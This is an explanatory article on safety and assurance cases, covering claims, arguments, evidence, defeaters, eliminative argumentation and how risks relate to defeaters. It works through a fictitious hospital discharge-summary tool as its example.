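# Risks and Defeaters in Safety Cases

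## Safety cases and the two ways they can fail

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The system may be a nuclear reactor, a railway, an insulin pump or a piece of software. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for arguments that may concern other properties, such as security.

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction there to 1965, while *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) traces their roots to the 1950s. Accidents did much to spread the practice. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The rail, aviation, defence, car and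 medical industries have since adopted safety cases. More recently, developers of the most capable AI models have too, with Anthropic and Google DeepMind both including them in their safety frameworks (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

Regulators ask for safety cases because prescriptive rules have known weaknesses. When the regulator writes detailed technical requirements, a company can show that it has met them without understanding its own risks, and the rules may hold back an industry whose technology changes quickly. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six British industries and described a shift over some twenty years towards setting goals instead. The regulator now sets the goal, and the manufacturer or operator has to show, by whatever means suit the system, that it has met that goal. Independent assessors then typically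 examine and challenge the safety case. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, thought a safety case should above all assure the operators themselves that their approach to safety is systematic, and secondarily assure the regulator.

Setting safety goals is difficult because somebody has to decide how much safety is enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive acknowledged this difficulty when chemical plants had to show that they had reduced their risks as far as "reasonably practicable". Habli and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, though they add that the same is true of most safety activities, whose effects are very hard to measure.

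### Claims, arguments and evidence

The hospital, the tool and all the figures in this example are fictitious. A hospital in England wants to use a software tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines the patient now takes. If a summary leaves out a current medicine and nobody notices, the family doctor may stop prescribing it.

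A real tool of this sort would fall under two National Health Service (NHS) standards, DCB0129 for developers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products. DCB0129 requires a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, according to the NHS's AI and Digital Regulations Service. Hospitals check a developer's compliance before deploying a product, as NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains. Both standards are under review, partly because they do not adequately cover AI, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

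The developer of the invented tool would like to conclude that it is safe, but that is too vague to test. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* that no evidence directly supports or refutes a statement such as "the system is adequately safe", so developers break it into smaller statements until they reach some that evidence can settle. Each of these true-or-false statements about the system is a claim. One of the developer's claims is that at most 1 in 1,000 summaries omits a current medicine. The evidence is the facts on which the lowest claims rest, in this case 3,000 checked summaries with no omission. The argument is the reasoning that leads from those 3,000 summaries to the claim about all summaries. It is the easiest of the three to leave unwritten, because the step from a clean test to a low error rate seems obvious.

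Two graphical notations oblige authors to write it down.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from the London consultancy Adelard. A CAE diagram is a tree with the main claim at the top and evidence at the tips. It is built from five standard "blocks", which Adelard derived from a study of real safety cases. The blocks can split a claim into parts (decomposition), replace it with an equivalent claim about something else (substitution), define part of it more precisely (concretion), compute or prove a value (calculation or proof), or support it directly with evidence (evidence incorporation). Each block can also include a side claim, which states why the step holds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI developer claims that it would detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within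 seven days. Three sub-claims cover the successive activities, including incident monitoring and an emergency shutdown. All three could be true and the total time could still exceed seven days if work stalled between activities. The side claim therefore states that the activities follow one another without delay, which gives reviewers a specific assumption to check.

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club publishes its rules as SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims appear as "goals" in rectangles, references to evidence as "solutions" in circles, and descriptions of the reasoning as "strategies" in parallelograms. Other symbols hold context, assumptions and justifications. A solid arrowhead means that one element supports another, and a hollow arrowhead means that one element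 gives context for another. The rules forbid loops, so no goal can support itself. Hawkins uses GSN to draw a small safety case for an insulin pump. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and context elements define "routine use" and "adequately safe". The strategy is to address each hazard in turn, with one goal each for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The standard states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

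### Why the arguments are mostly inductive

True premises guarantee the conclusion of a deductive argument, but they only make the conclusion of an inductive argument probable. The discharge-summary argument is inductive because the next summary could contain an omission even after 3,000 clean ones. Hawkins observes that most safety arguments are inductive. Both notations draw on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who set out the elements of such reasoning in the 1950s. His "data" correspond to the evidence, and his "warrant" is the reason for thinking the data bear on the claim.

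| Toulmin's element | Role | In the discharge-summary example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The facts that support the claim | 3,000 checked summaries, no omission |
| Claim | The conclusion | At most 1 in 1,000 summaries omits a current medicine |
| Warrant | The reason that links data to claim | The checked summaries resemble those the tool will write in use, and the checkers would have noticed an omission |
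| Backing | Support for the warrant | Records of how the developer chose the summaries and trained the checkers |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the claim might not hold | Patients whose medicines change on the day they leave |
| Qualifier | The strength of the conclusion | "With 95% confidence" |

Some specialists think practitioners accept too much induction. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want the steps of a case to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Making the warrant an explicit premise turns an inductive step into a deductive one. In the seven-day example, the three sub-claims do not entail the conclusion on their own, but it follows by elementary logic once we add the side claim that, if all three hold, the model will be offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues recommend using only two rules of inference for such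 steps: joining several claims into one, and inferring B from A and "if A then B".

Moving the doubt from a step into a side claim makes a case easier to inspect but does not remove the doubt. Somebody still has to judge whether work might stall. The lowest claims in the tree also depend on induction, because their evidence comes from measurement, and no measurement entails a claim about summaries that the tool has yet to write. For these claims, Barrett and colleagues ask only that the support pass a threshold of credibility fixed in advance.

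### What 3,000 clean summaries show

When a developer's tests turn up no failures, a statistical shortcut called the "rule of three" can help gauge how strong that evidence is. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because a record of no complications can look like proof that an operation carries no danger. They give the rule for n above 30.

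The derivation, which *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) sketches, is short. Suppose that every summary has the same probability p of omitting a medicine, independently of the others. The chance that n summaries in a row are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

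Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

For 3,000 summaries, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.001, which matches the 1 in 1,000 in the claim. The exact equation gives 0.000998, so the test only just supports the claim. A sample with no omissions would need at least 2,995 summaries to support it. If the checkers had found even one omission among the 3,000, the upper limit would have risen to about 0.0016, and the developer could no longer have made the claim at this level of confidence.

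The 1 in 1,000 is part of the claim and describes the tool, while the 95% describes how well the test supports the claim. Barrett and colleagues explain the distinction with a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow and whose forecasts of sun have been right 95% of the time. That 95% describes the forecaster's reliability rather than tomorrow's weather.

The comparison slightly favours the developer. A forecaster's record reflects every cause of error, whereas the 95% in the rule of three accounts only for chance. A tool that omits medicines more often than the claim permits might still produce 3,000 clean summaries by luck. The calculation does not cover anything in the warrant. If all 3,000 summaries came from a surgical ward where most patients take one medicine or none, the arithmetic would be the same, but the result would be very weak evidence about a ward for older patients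 who take ten.

### Harm, hazard and risk

So far the example has concerned an error rate, which does not by itself endanger anyone. Safety engineers have standard terms for how a fault leads to an injury. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely within the US Department of Defense, takes most of its terms from the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. A harm is an undesirable impact on individuals, property, the environment, society or the outcome of a mission. A hazard is a real or potential condition that can lead to a harm, and a mishap is the event, or series of events, that results in one. Risk, in its conventional sense, combines the severity of a mishap with the probability that it will occur.

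In the hospital, the hazard is that the tool can leave a current medicine out of a summary. A mishap would be the chain of events in which a summary omits an epilepsy drug, the family doctor does not renew it and the patient has a seizure. The seizure is the harm. The conventional risk therefore depends not only on the 1 in 1,000 figure but also on how often someone catches the omission in time and which medicine is missing. Omitting a skin cream counts as the same kind of error as omitting an epilepsy drug but would do far less harm.

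None of these definitions covers the surgical ward example. A badly chosen sample injures nobody and does not make the tool more likely to drop a medicine, but it removes the developer's grounds for the claim, even if the tool is faultless. Specialists call this kind of reason for doubt a defeater. Some authors also write risks into the safety case itself as threats to its claims, so the two terms begin to overlap. Kapusta and colleagues stretch the word "risk" a little when they write that assurance has to weigh both the known residual risks and "the risks related to the understanding of risks".

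The hospital has two reasons to question the claim that at most 1 in 1,000 summaries omits a current medicine. The tool may omit medicines more often than that, or the test may not show what the developer thinks it shows. Are these one kind of threat to the claim, or two?

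## Defeaters as reasons to doubt an argument

In 1970, the American philosopher John Pollock distinguished reasons for thinking that a conclusion is false from reasons for thinking that an argument fails to establish it, as Prakken and Horty recount in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. About forty years later, safety engineers adopted both types of defeater, along with a third that Pollock had not listed.

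### From red lights to safety cases

Pollock worked in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, but the idea of defeat came from law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that a contract may meet the standard definition and still fail because of exceptional circumstances. Roderick Chisholm later argued that perception works similarly. If something looks red, we may presume it is red until we learn that all the light in the room is red. Philosophers call such reasoning "defeasible" because new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable beforehand.

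Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, calls a reason that creates such a presumption a prima facie reason. If P is a prima facie reason for Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason to deny Q, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to deny that P would be true only if Q were. If someone who saw the object in daylight reports that it is white, the report is a rebutting defeater for the conclusion that it is red. The red lamp is an undercutting defeater, because a white object and a red one would both look red under it. Learning about the lamp removes the reason to think that the object is red but gives no reason to think that it is some other colour.

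Pollock held that these two types cover every case. In *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, Prakken also allowed attacks on an argument's premises and named the result undermining defeat. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein then applied all three types to assurance cases in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012). A year later, their *Eliminative Induction* illustrated the three types with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

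| Type of defeater | Casts doubt on | Tweety | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | An audit of 1,000 later summaries finds four omissions |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat | The checkers used the tool's own medicine list |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Tweety belongs to a flying species but is still a juvenile | All 3,000 test summaries came from one ward with short notes |

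### Three doubts about the discharge summaries

The audit bears directly on the claim. If the tool omitted a current medicine from 1 summary in 1,000, an audit of 1,000 summaries would find one omission on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. The audit result is therefore a good reason to think the true rate is higher, though not proof. It fits Pollock's definition of a rebutting defeater better than the stricter one Goodenough and colleagues adopted in 2012, which requires that the defeater, if true, make the claim necessarily false.

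The developer could not support the claim by pooling the test and the audit. Together they show four omissions in 4,000 summaries, which is exactly 1 in 1,000, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.0023, more than twice what the claim allows. Pooling also hides the fact that all four omissions fell in the last quarter of the summaries. If the tool had erred at the same rate throughout, the chance of this would be (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, so the test probably differed from ordinary use in some way.

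One possible explanation is that the tool drafted each summary from a list of medicines it had extracted from the patient's notes, and the checkers compared the summary with that same list. A medicine that the tool failed to extract would be missing from both, so the checkers would record no omission. This possibility is an undermining defeater because the argument relies on 3,000 summaries having no omissions, and nobody has established that they had none.

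The choice of ward could also explain the difference, even if the checkers did everything right. Short notes give the tool few chances to overlook a medicine. As with the surgical ward, even 3,000 complete summaries would therefore be weak evidence about other wards. Like the red lamp, the choice of ward gives no reason to think the claim is false.

These doubts need different repairs. After the audit, the developer has to improve the tool or make a weaker claim. After the checkers' mistake, the developer has to check again against an independent record, such as the pharmacy's, but may not need to change the tool. For the single ward, the developer can test elsewhere or restrict the claim to wards of that kind. Goodenough and colleagues describe the same choice for a system that fails in the cold, where the developer can fix it or claim only that it works above freezing.

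The line between undermining and undercutting depends partly on how the developer words the evidence. "The 3,000 summaries contained no omission" may be false if the checkers used the wrong list, so the list is an undermining defeater. "The checkers reported no omission in 3,000 summaries" is true whatever list they used. The doubt then concerns the inference from their report to the summaries themselves, so it is undercutting. Pollock did not need undermining as a third type because a doubtful premise is usually the conclusion of some earlier inference. Bloomfield and Rushby also use only two terms in their 2020 paper. They apply "undercutting" to any evidence that is insufficient or too loosely related to the claim, and "rebutting" to evidence that contradicts it.

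One fact can also supply two defeaters. Prakken and Horty build two arguments from the observation that Tweety looks like a penguin, one that Tweety cannot fly and another merely that statistics about birds in general are no guide to penguins. The three types are therefore more useful for finding doubts than for classifying them.

### Eliminative argumentation

People writing an ordinary safety case gather support for a claim. In eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, they look for reasons to doubt the claim and try to eliminate them. On this view, they are entitled to confidence in the claim only so far as they have looked for such reasons and eliminated them. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 criticised scientists for generalising from lists of favourable instances.

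Goodenough and colleagues use the example of a claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. They start with two observations that would show the claim to be false: experts finding an ambiguous marking, or users pressing the wrong key because of one. They then answer these doubts with a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors.

The next doubts concern the evidence and the inferences. The reviewers may have looked at an old design or followed a poor procedure. The logs may be inaccurate. There may have been too few trials, the users may have been atypical, or they may have used the keypad in atypical conditions. These six doubts replace the two general ones, so the analyst counts six rather than eight. The analyst could keep refining the doubts forever, but in practice stops when they can think of no further doubt that seems credible.

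In the example, evidence or argument eliminates four of the six doubts, leaving those about untypical users and untypical conditions. Goodenough and colleagues write the resulting confidence as 4|6, which they read as "4 out of 6". In general, i|n means that the analyst has identified n doubts and eliminated i of them. They call this a Baconian probability, but it is not a probability in the usual sense, and it cannot be reduced like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts and 1|2 leaves one.

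The invented developer could draw up a similar list before the audit takes place:

| Doubt | Type | State |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in daily use contain more omissions than the claim allows | Rebutting | Open |
| The developer tested a different version from the one the hospital will install | Undermining | Eliminated by release records |
| The checkers missed omissions because they used the tool's own list | Undermining | Open |
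| The sample is too small | Undercutting | Eliminated by the rule of three |
| The test covered only one ward | Undercutting | Open |

The score is 2|5. Another 3,000 clean summaries from the same ward, checked in the same way, would halve the statistical upper limit to 1 in 2,000 but would not change the score, because they would remove none of the open doubts. The method's best feature is that more evidence raises the score only if it removes a doubt. Goodenough and colleagues call a successful test result meaningless until somebody explains which doubt it eliminates.

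Goodenough and colleagues prefer their Baconian measure to an ordinary probability because they think it gives a more informative account of what a test achieved. In their 2012 report, they imagine a small program made of four blocks of code. Block 1 leads to either block 2 or block 3, and both lead to block 4. Each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error so gross that running the block would always reveal it. Before any test, the probability that the program is free of such errors is already 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. A successful run through blocks 1, 2 and 4 raises that probability only to 0.999, but it raises confidence on the Baconian measure from 0|4 to 3|4.

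### What the count is worth

The main weakness of the measure is that the score depends on what the analyst chooses to count. In the same program, an analyst could count routes instead of blocks. There are two routes, and the test covered one of them, so the confidence is 1|2 instead of 3|4, even though the program and the test have not changed.

Goodenough and colleagues give this example themselves and reply that nobody should compare scores from differently built arguments, and that one doubt remains whichever way the doubts are counted. They advise developers to focus on the doubts they have not eliminated, since those show what work is left.

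Their reply does not fully justify the number, because the count of remaining doubts also depends on how the analyst divides them. If the hospital has twelve wards, "the test covered only one ward" could become eleven doubts, one for each untested ward. The score would fall from 2|5 to 2|15, and the number of open doubts would rise from three to thirteen, although the developer would know as much about the tool as before.

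Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, a report for NASA, objects that doubts also differ greatly in weight. A developer may have tested the wrong version of the software, or random memory errors may have corrupted the test report while somebody was typing it. Both are defeaters, and each adds one to n, although hardly anyone would worry about the memory errors. Goodenough and his colleagues had answered that an honest developer would not pad a case with trivial doubts just to eliminate them, but Graydon points out that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty differently.

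The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who devised the i|n notation, had guarded against this problem. In one of Cohen's examples, Karl von Frisch tested whether bees can tell colours apart, and also had to vary the shape and smell of the food source in case the bees were relying on those. In Cohen's scheme, scientists rank such variables by how likely they are to upset a hypothesis, and each test includes all the variations from the tests before it. A hypothesis that passes test 3 has therefore passed tests 1 and 2, so it has more support than one that stopped at test 2. The ranks do not show how much more, so adding them up makes no sense. Doubts in a safety case usually have no such order, so a case that scores 3|5 may have weaker support than one that scores 2|5. Graydon found no study showing that such reversals are rare enough to ignore.

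Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2016) try to make the count more mathematical in *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*, but their method makes the difficulty worse. They use the numbers of eliminated and remaining doubts as the two parameters of a beta distribution. Graydon reports that they want eight doubts eliminated out of ten to count for more than four out of five, because the analyst has found and removed more of them. An analyst could get the same increase by splitting each of the five doubts in two.

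The list of doubts is useful even without the score. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical devices, prepared six assurance cases with GSN between 2010 and 2016 and then used eliminative induction for its certification in 2018. The company describes the method as "still not quantitative" but thinks it makes an assurance case more honest. This is one company's opinion of its own work, but the company is right to value the method for that honesty rather than for a score.

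### Defeaters as claims in Assurance 2.0

The score i|n also treats a doubt that nobody has examined in the same way as one that somebody has confirmed. If the audit takes place and finds its four omissions, the first doubt on the developer's list has turned out to be correct, but the score is still 2|5. Goodenough and his co-authors would expect the developer to repair the tool or change the claim at this point, but the notation does not show that either is needed.

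Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, treat a defeater as a claim contrary to some part of the main case. Their software draws it as a red oval pointing at the claim, argument or piece of evidence it challenges. A defeater may start out as vague as "I think there's something missing here", and they call it a doubt until someone investigates it. The investigation then becomes a subcase beneath the defeater, with its own claims, arguments and evidence.

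Every claim in the case is true, false or unsupported. A parent claim counts as true only if all its subclaims and any side claim are true. A defeater affects the claim it concerns as follows:

| State of the defeater | Effect on the claim | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Open: the investigation has not started or is incomplete | Unsupported | The developer investigates |
| Refuted: the defeater is false | The same status as if nobody had raised the defeater | The defeater stays in the case as a comment for later readers |
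| Sustained: the defeater is true | Unsupported | The developer changes the argument, and perhaps the system, or knowingly accepts a residual doubt |

An unsupported claim leaves its parent claim unsupported, and so on up the tree. A single unresolved doubt near the bottom can therefore leave the whole case unsupported.

A sustained defeater does not make the claim false, for the reason Pollock gave for the red lamp. If the developer confirms that all the test summaries came from one ward, the argument for the claim has failed, but the tool may still omit medicines from fewer than 1 summary in 1,000. Concluding that the claim is false would be denying the antecedent, the mistake of inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A". Since open and sustained defeaters have the same effect on the claim, a reader has to look at the defeater itself to learn whether the case needs more investigation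 or a repair.

Bloomfield and colleagues make an exception for what they call an exact defeater, which is the precise negation of a claim. The claim is therefore true exactly when the defeater is false. This lets them express an eliminative argument inside Assurance 2.0. The developer attaches the defeater "the system is unsafe" to the claim "the system is safe" and tries to refute the defeater. Any one cause of danger would make the system unsafe, so the developer has to rule out every one.

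Evidence can also make a claim false directly. To judge how strongly some evidence E bears on a claim C, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend measures such as this one, by the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A clearly positive result from comparing the two supports the claim, a result near zero leaves it unsupported, and a strongly negative one indicates that it is false.

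If the true rate of omissions were 1 in 1,000, an audit of 1,000 summaries would have about a 1.5% chance of finding exactly four, compared with about 20% if the rate were 4 in 1,000. The measure, which is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, is about −1.1. (No other alternative rate would give a result less favourable to the claim, because 4 in 1,000 fits the audit best.) In the original test, if the checkers used the tool's own list, they would probably have reported no omissions whether the tool was good or bad. The two probabilities would then be nearly equal, and the logarithm of their ratio would be close to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers into such formulas. They want assessors to ask the underlying question of whether the evidence would have looked any different had the claim been false.

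### Doubting a doubt

A defeater may itself be mistaken, so it can have defeaters of its own. Under Pollock's generous rule, an argument regains its force if every one of its defeaters is defeated. Suppose a colleague warns an observer that the lamp is red, but the observer then learns that the colleague was thinking of a different room. The observer may again presume that the red-looking object is red.

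Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a developer must show that a first-level defeater is false before the main claim can count as supported. Bloomfield and colleagues present second-level defeaters as a way to refute first-level ones, but an ordinary second-level defeater only makes the first-level one unsupported, and the main claim remains unsupported too.

One defeater might be that the checkers missed omissions because they used the tool's own list. A manager might object that pharmacists normally look over those lists, so they were probably complete. This weakens the doubt but does not refute it, so the claim remains unsupported. If the developer instead compares all 3,000 summaries with the pharmacy's records and finds every current medicine there, then there were no omissions for the checkers to miss. The defeater is false, and this doubt no longer counts against the claim. Requiring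 refutation puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right where a wrong answer could injure a patient.

Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that if a first-level defeater simply denies a claim and a second-level defeater simply denies that denial, the argument is back where it began. A useful second-level defeater adds something new, usually by disputing a particular step in the first defeater's subcase.

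Their example concerns an electrician who has installed a light. The top claim is that the light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and a side claim is that there is nothing else to consider. A defeater disputes the side claim, because any of the three parts might work today but fail soon. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED refutes the possibility that it will soon wear out. But nobody has yet examined how long the switch or the wiring will last, so both the defeater and the top claim remain unsupported. The investigation shows that the problem is the word "OK", so the developer rewrites the claim to state that the light works now and should go on working for a stated time. In 2024, the software did not yet automate this kind of reasoning about refutation.

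### When has one looked hard enough?

Eliminating all n doubts on the list gives a score of n|n, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence. The score covers only the doubts on the list. If someone later points out that the hospital is about to change the format of its notes, that is a new doubt, and a score of 5|5 becomes 5|6.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use a stricter criterion, indefeasibility, under which a belief is justified only if people have attended to every doubt they have identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This does not require certainty, since they may have examined some doubts and accepted them. A belief fails the criterion if there may be important doubts that nobody has thought of, or if someone has noticed a doubt and ignored it. By this standard, the case that scored 5|5 was never justified if the change of format was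 foreseeable and could affect the error rate.

Developers cannot examine doubts that nobody has thought of. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise more doubts, and say that at some point developers decide they have resolved enough and move on. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that a judgement of indefeasibility may rest on a hazard analysis, which no one can declare perfect. Much therefore depends on what counts as "credible" and who decides. In practice the criterion serves more to keep developers searching for doubts than as a test that a case can pass. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, for example, that developers build a "countercase", a full assurance case for the opposite of their top claim, to guard against seeing only what they hope to see.

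Because the judgement is fallible, Assurance 2.0 allows developers to attach a probability to it. By default, the doubt about a parent claim (one minus confidence) is the sum of the doubts about the claims beneath it. Three subclaims and a side claim that each carry 1% doubt leave 4% doubt about the parent, or 96% confidence. This sum avoids the trouble with i|n, because splitting a 3% doubt into three doubts of 1% each doesn't change the total. However, somebody has to estimate the percentages, often with little evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues use the sums to decide where a case needs more work, but rely on the judgement of indefeasibility for the verdict on the case.

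They also compare the search for defeaters in an argument with hazard analysis of a system. But Goodenough's (2015) slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, give the presence of a hazard as itself an example of a rebutting defeater, because it would contradict the claim that the system is safe. If so, the tool's tendency to drop medicines is already a defeater, and anyone who wants to record it in the safety case as a risk instead needs a reason.

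## Defining a risk as a threat to a claim

In a safety case, a risk is a threat to the credibility of a claim or argument. Under this definition, the developer of the discharge-summary tool would record the tool's tendency to omit medicines as a risk. The entry would give the origin, the hazard, the impact on patients and the mitigation, and link them to the claims the hazard could make false.

This definition is not standard, and neither CAE nor GSN has a symbol for a risk. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, build their templates from claims, arguments and evidence, and treat "risk-based" as one of five types of argument. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues come a little closer in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*. They studied a system card, the document in which an AI developer describes a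 model and its safety tests. They allow a claim in such a card to state a "threat that was mitigated", but that threat is the subject of the claim, whereas a threat in the definition above counts against the claim.

Some work that does not define a risk as a threat to a claim still supports listing risks separately from defeaters. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* divides a case into a safety argument, which shows how the developer manages each hazard, and a confidence argument, which gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar division within a single argument. To show that an AI system poses no cyber risk, the developer identifies the critical ways in which it could do damage and argues that none of them poses an unacceptable risk. Defeaters are a separate component, which states why the evidence may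 fail to support a claim. In both schemes, the dangers determine which claims the developer has to make, and doubts about the support for those claims are handled separately. A ward pharmacist can then find out what could go wrong with the tool without reading through doubts about sampling.

### From a hazard to a threatened claim

A dropped medicine harms a patient, whereas a threat to credibility sounds like a problem for the developer. Three steps connect them:

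1. The claim sets a limit on how often harm occurs.
2. The hazard, if nobody did anything about it, would cause more harm than the limit allows.
3. The claim is therefore false unless something keeps the hazard in check.

Suppose the developer's top claim is that the tool causes serious harm at most once in 100,000 summaries. The tool omits a current medicine from 1 summary in 1,000, and 1 omission in 20 would seriously harm the patient if nobody noticed it. Without any safeguard, the rate of serious harm is 1/1,000 × 1/20, or 5 in 100,000. This is five times the limit, so the hazard threatens the claim. If a pharmacist checks every summary and catches nine omissions out of ten, the rate falls to 0.5 in 100,000 and the claim is true.

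The first step holds for most safety claims because engineers usually define safety in terms of risk. For road vehicles, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) points out that the argument therefore has to rest on the risk that remains.

The second step is less secure. Some hazards are too rare or too mild to break the limit on their own. Omitting a skin cream, for example, hardly affects a claim about serious harm. But small hazards can break the limit together. If the tool also gets doses wrong, and these errors cause serious harm 0.7 times in 100,000 summaries, each hazard is within the limit of 1 but the total is 1.2. *Safety case template for frontier AI* presumes that acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. A developer who cannot presume this has to compare each risk with the top claim as well as with the smaller claim about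 that hazard.

### How this differs from conventional risk

Risk conventionally means a quantity that combines the severity of a harm with its probability. In the example, this quantity falls by 90% when the pharmacist starts checking. Here, a risk is an entry in a document, and it stays there even after the quantity falls because the claim now depends on the pharmacist.

The conventional risk of the unchecked tool is the same whatever anyone claims about it, but whether the omissions threaten a claim depends on the limit the claim sets. If the developer claimed only that serious harm occurs at most once in 10,000 summaries, the unchecked tool's rate of serious harm would be well below the limit. The omissions would then not threaten the claim, although they would injure just as many patients.

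Limits on tolerable risk vary widely. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the tolerability of risk as a social and political issue, and report a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths in accidents caused by human drivers. A fault that doesn't defeat a claim about ordinary cars could therefore defeat the corresponding claim about driverless ones.

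A developer can remove a threat to a claim either by making the hazard rarer or less harmful, or by claiming less. Only the first protects patients, and a definition of risk that refers only to claims does not distinguish between them.

### Nearly the same words

Replacing "threat" with "challenge" would make this definition of a risk almost a definition of a defeater. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, write that defeaters "challenge the credibility of claims, evidence, and inference rules". Gohar (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, uses the term for incomplete evidence and gaps in reasoning that can call a case's credibility into question. In an online vocabulary of GSN terms from fortiss, a defeater can target any part of an argument.

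The overlap is more than verbal, because Goodenough counts a hazard as a rebutting defeater. Such a defeater begins with "Unless" in the notation of eliminative argumentation, so the developer could write the hazard beneath the claim as "Unless the tool drops a current medicine and nobody notices".

The definition of a risk is also too broad. The test that covered only one ward threatens the credibility of an argument, so on a literal reading it is a risk, although it injures nobody. Deleting the words "or argument" would exclude this test but not the audit that found four omissions in 1,000 summaries. The audit threatens the claim itself, but it is only evidence of a hazard, and it would be odd to list a well-run audit among the tool's dangers.

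Defeaters are analogous to hazards, a comparison Bloomfield and Rushby had already made in 2020, but they are not the same thing. Bloomfield and colleagues add that some defeaters may reveal hazards that nobody had considered. If a reviewer objects that the test included no handwritten notes, and the developer then finds that the tool cannot read them, the objection has uncovered a danger to patients. The developer still needs a way to tell whether an entry describes the objection or the danger.

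### Four ways to draw the line

| Test | A risk | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Concerns the system and the people it affects | Concerns the evidence or the reasoning |
| Remedy | Change the system or how people use it | Repair the argument |
| Form | Four parts: origin, hazard, impact, mitigation | One statement |
| Closure | Reduce it, then accept what is left | Refute it |

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* gives a practical version of the subject-matter test. Under this version, everything in the safety argument should have a direct role in the causal chain to the hazard. A tool's failure to extract an epilepsy drug from the notes has such a role, but the checkers' choice of list does not, because a patient whose summary lacks the drug is in the same danger whichever list the checkers used months earlier.

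Poor evidence can still contribute to an injury, because the flawed check may have persuaded the hospital to install a tool it would otherwise have refused. But the check contributes only through that decision, so the test works if one assumes the hospital has decided to install the tool and asks what could then harm a patient.

Deciding where the system ends is harder. Suppose the pharmacists catch only five omissions out of ten instead of nine, which raises the rate of serious harm to 2.5 in 100,000. If "the system" means only the software, the argument contains a false assumption about the software's surroundings, which seems to be a defeater. If the system includes the pharmacists, their weak check is part of the path to injury and is therefore a risk. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the wider boundary. They say that considering only the equipment, or in AI only the algorithm, is a cause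 of failure in complex systems. The wider boundary also makes sense because safety is a claim about what happens to patients, and the harm is the same whether the software or the pharmacist let the omission through.

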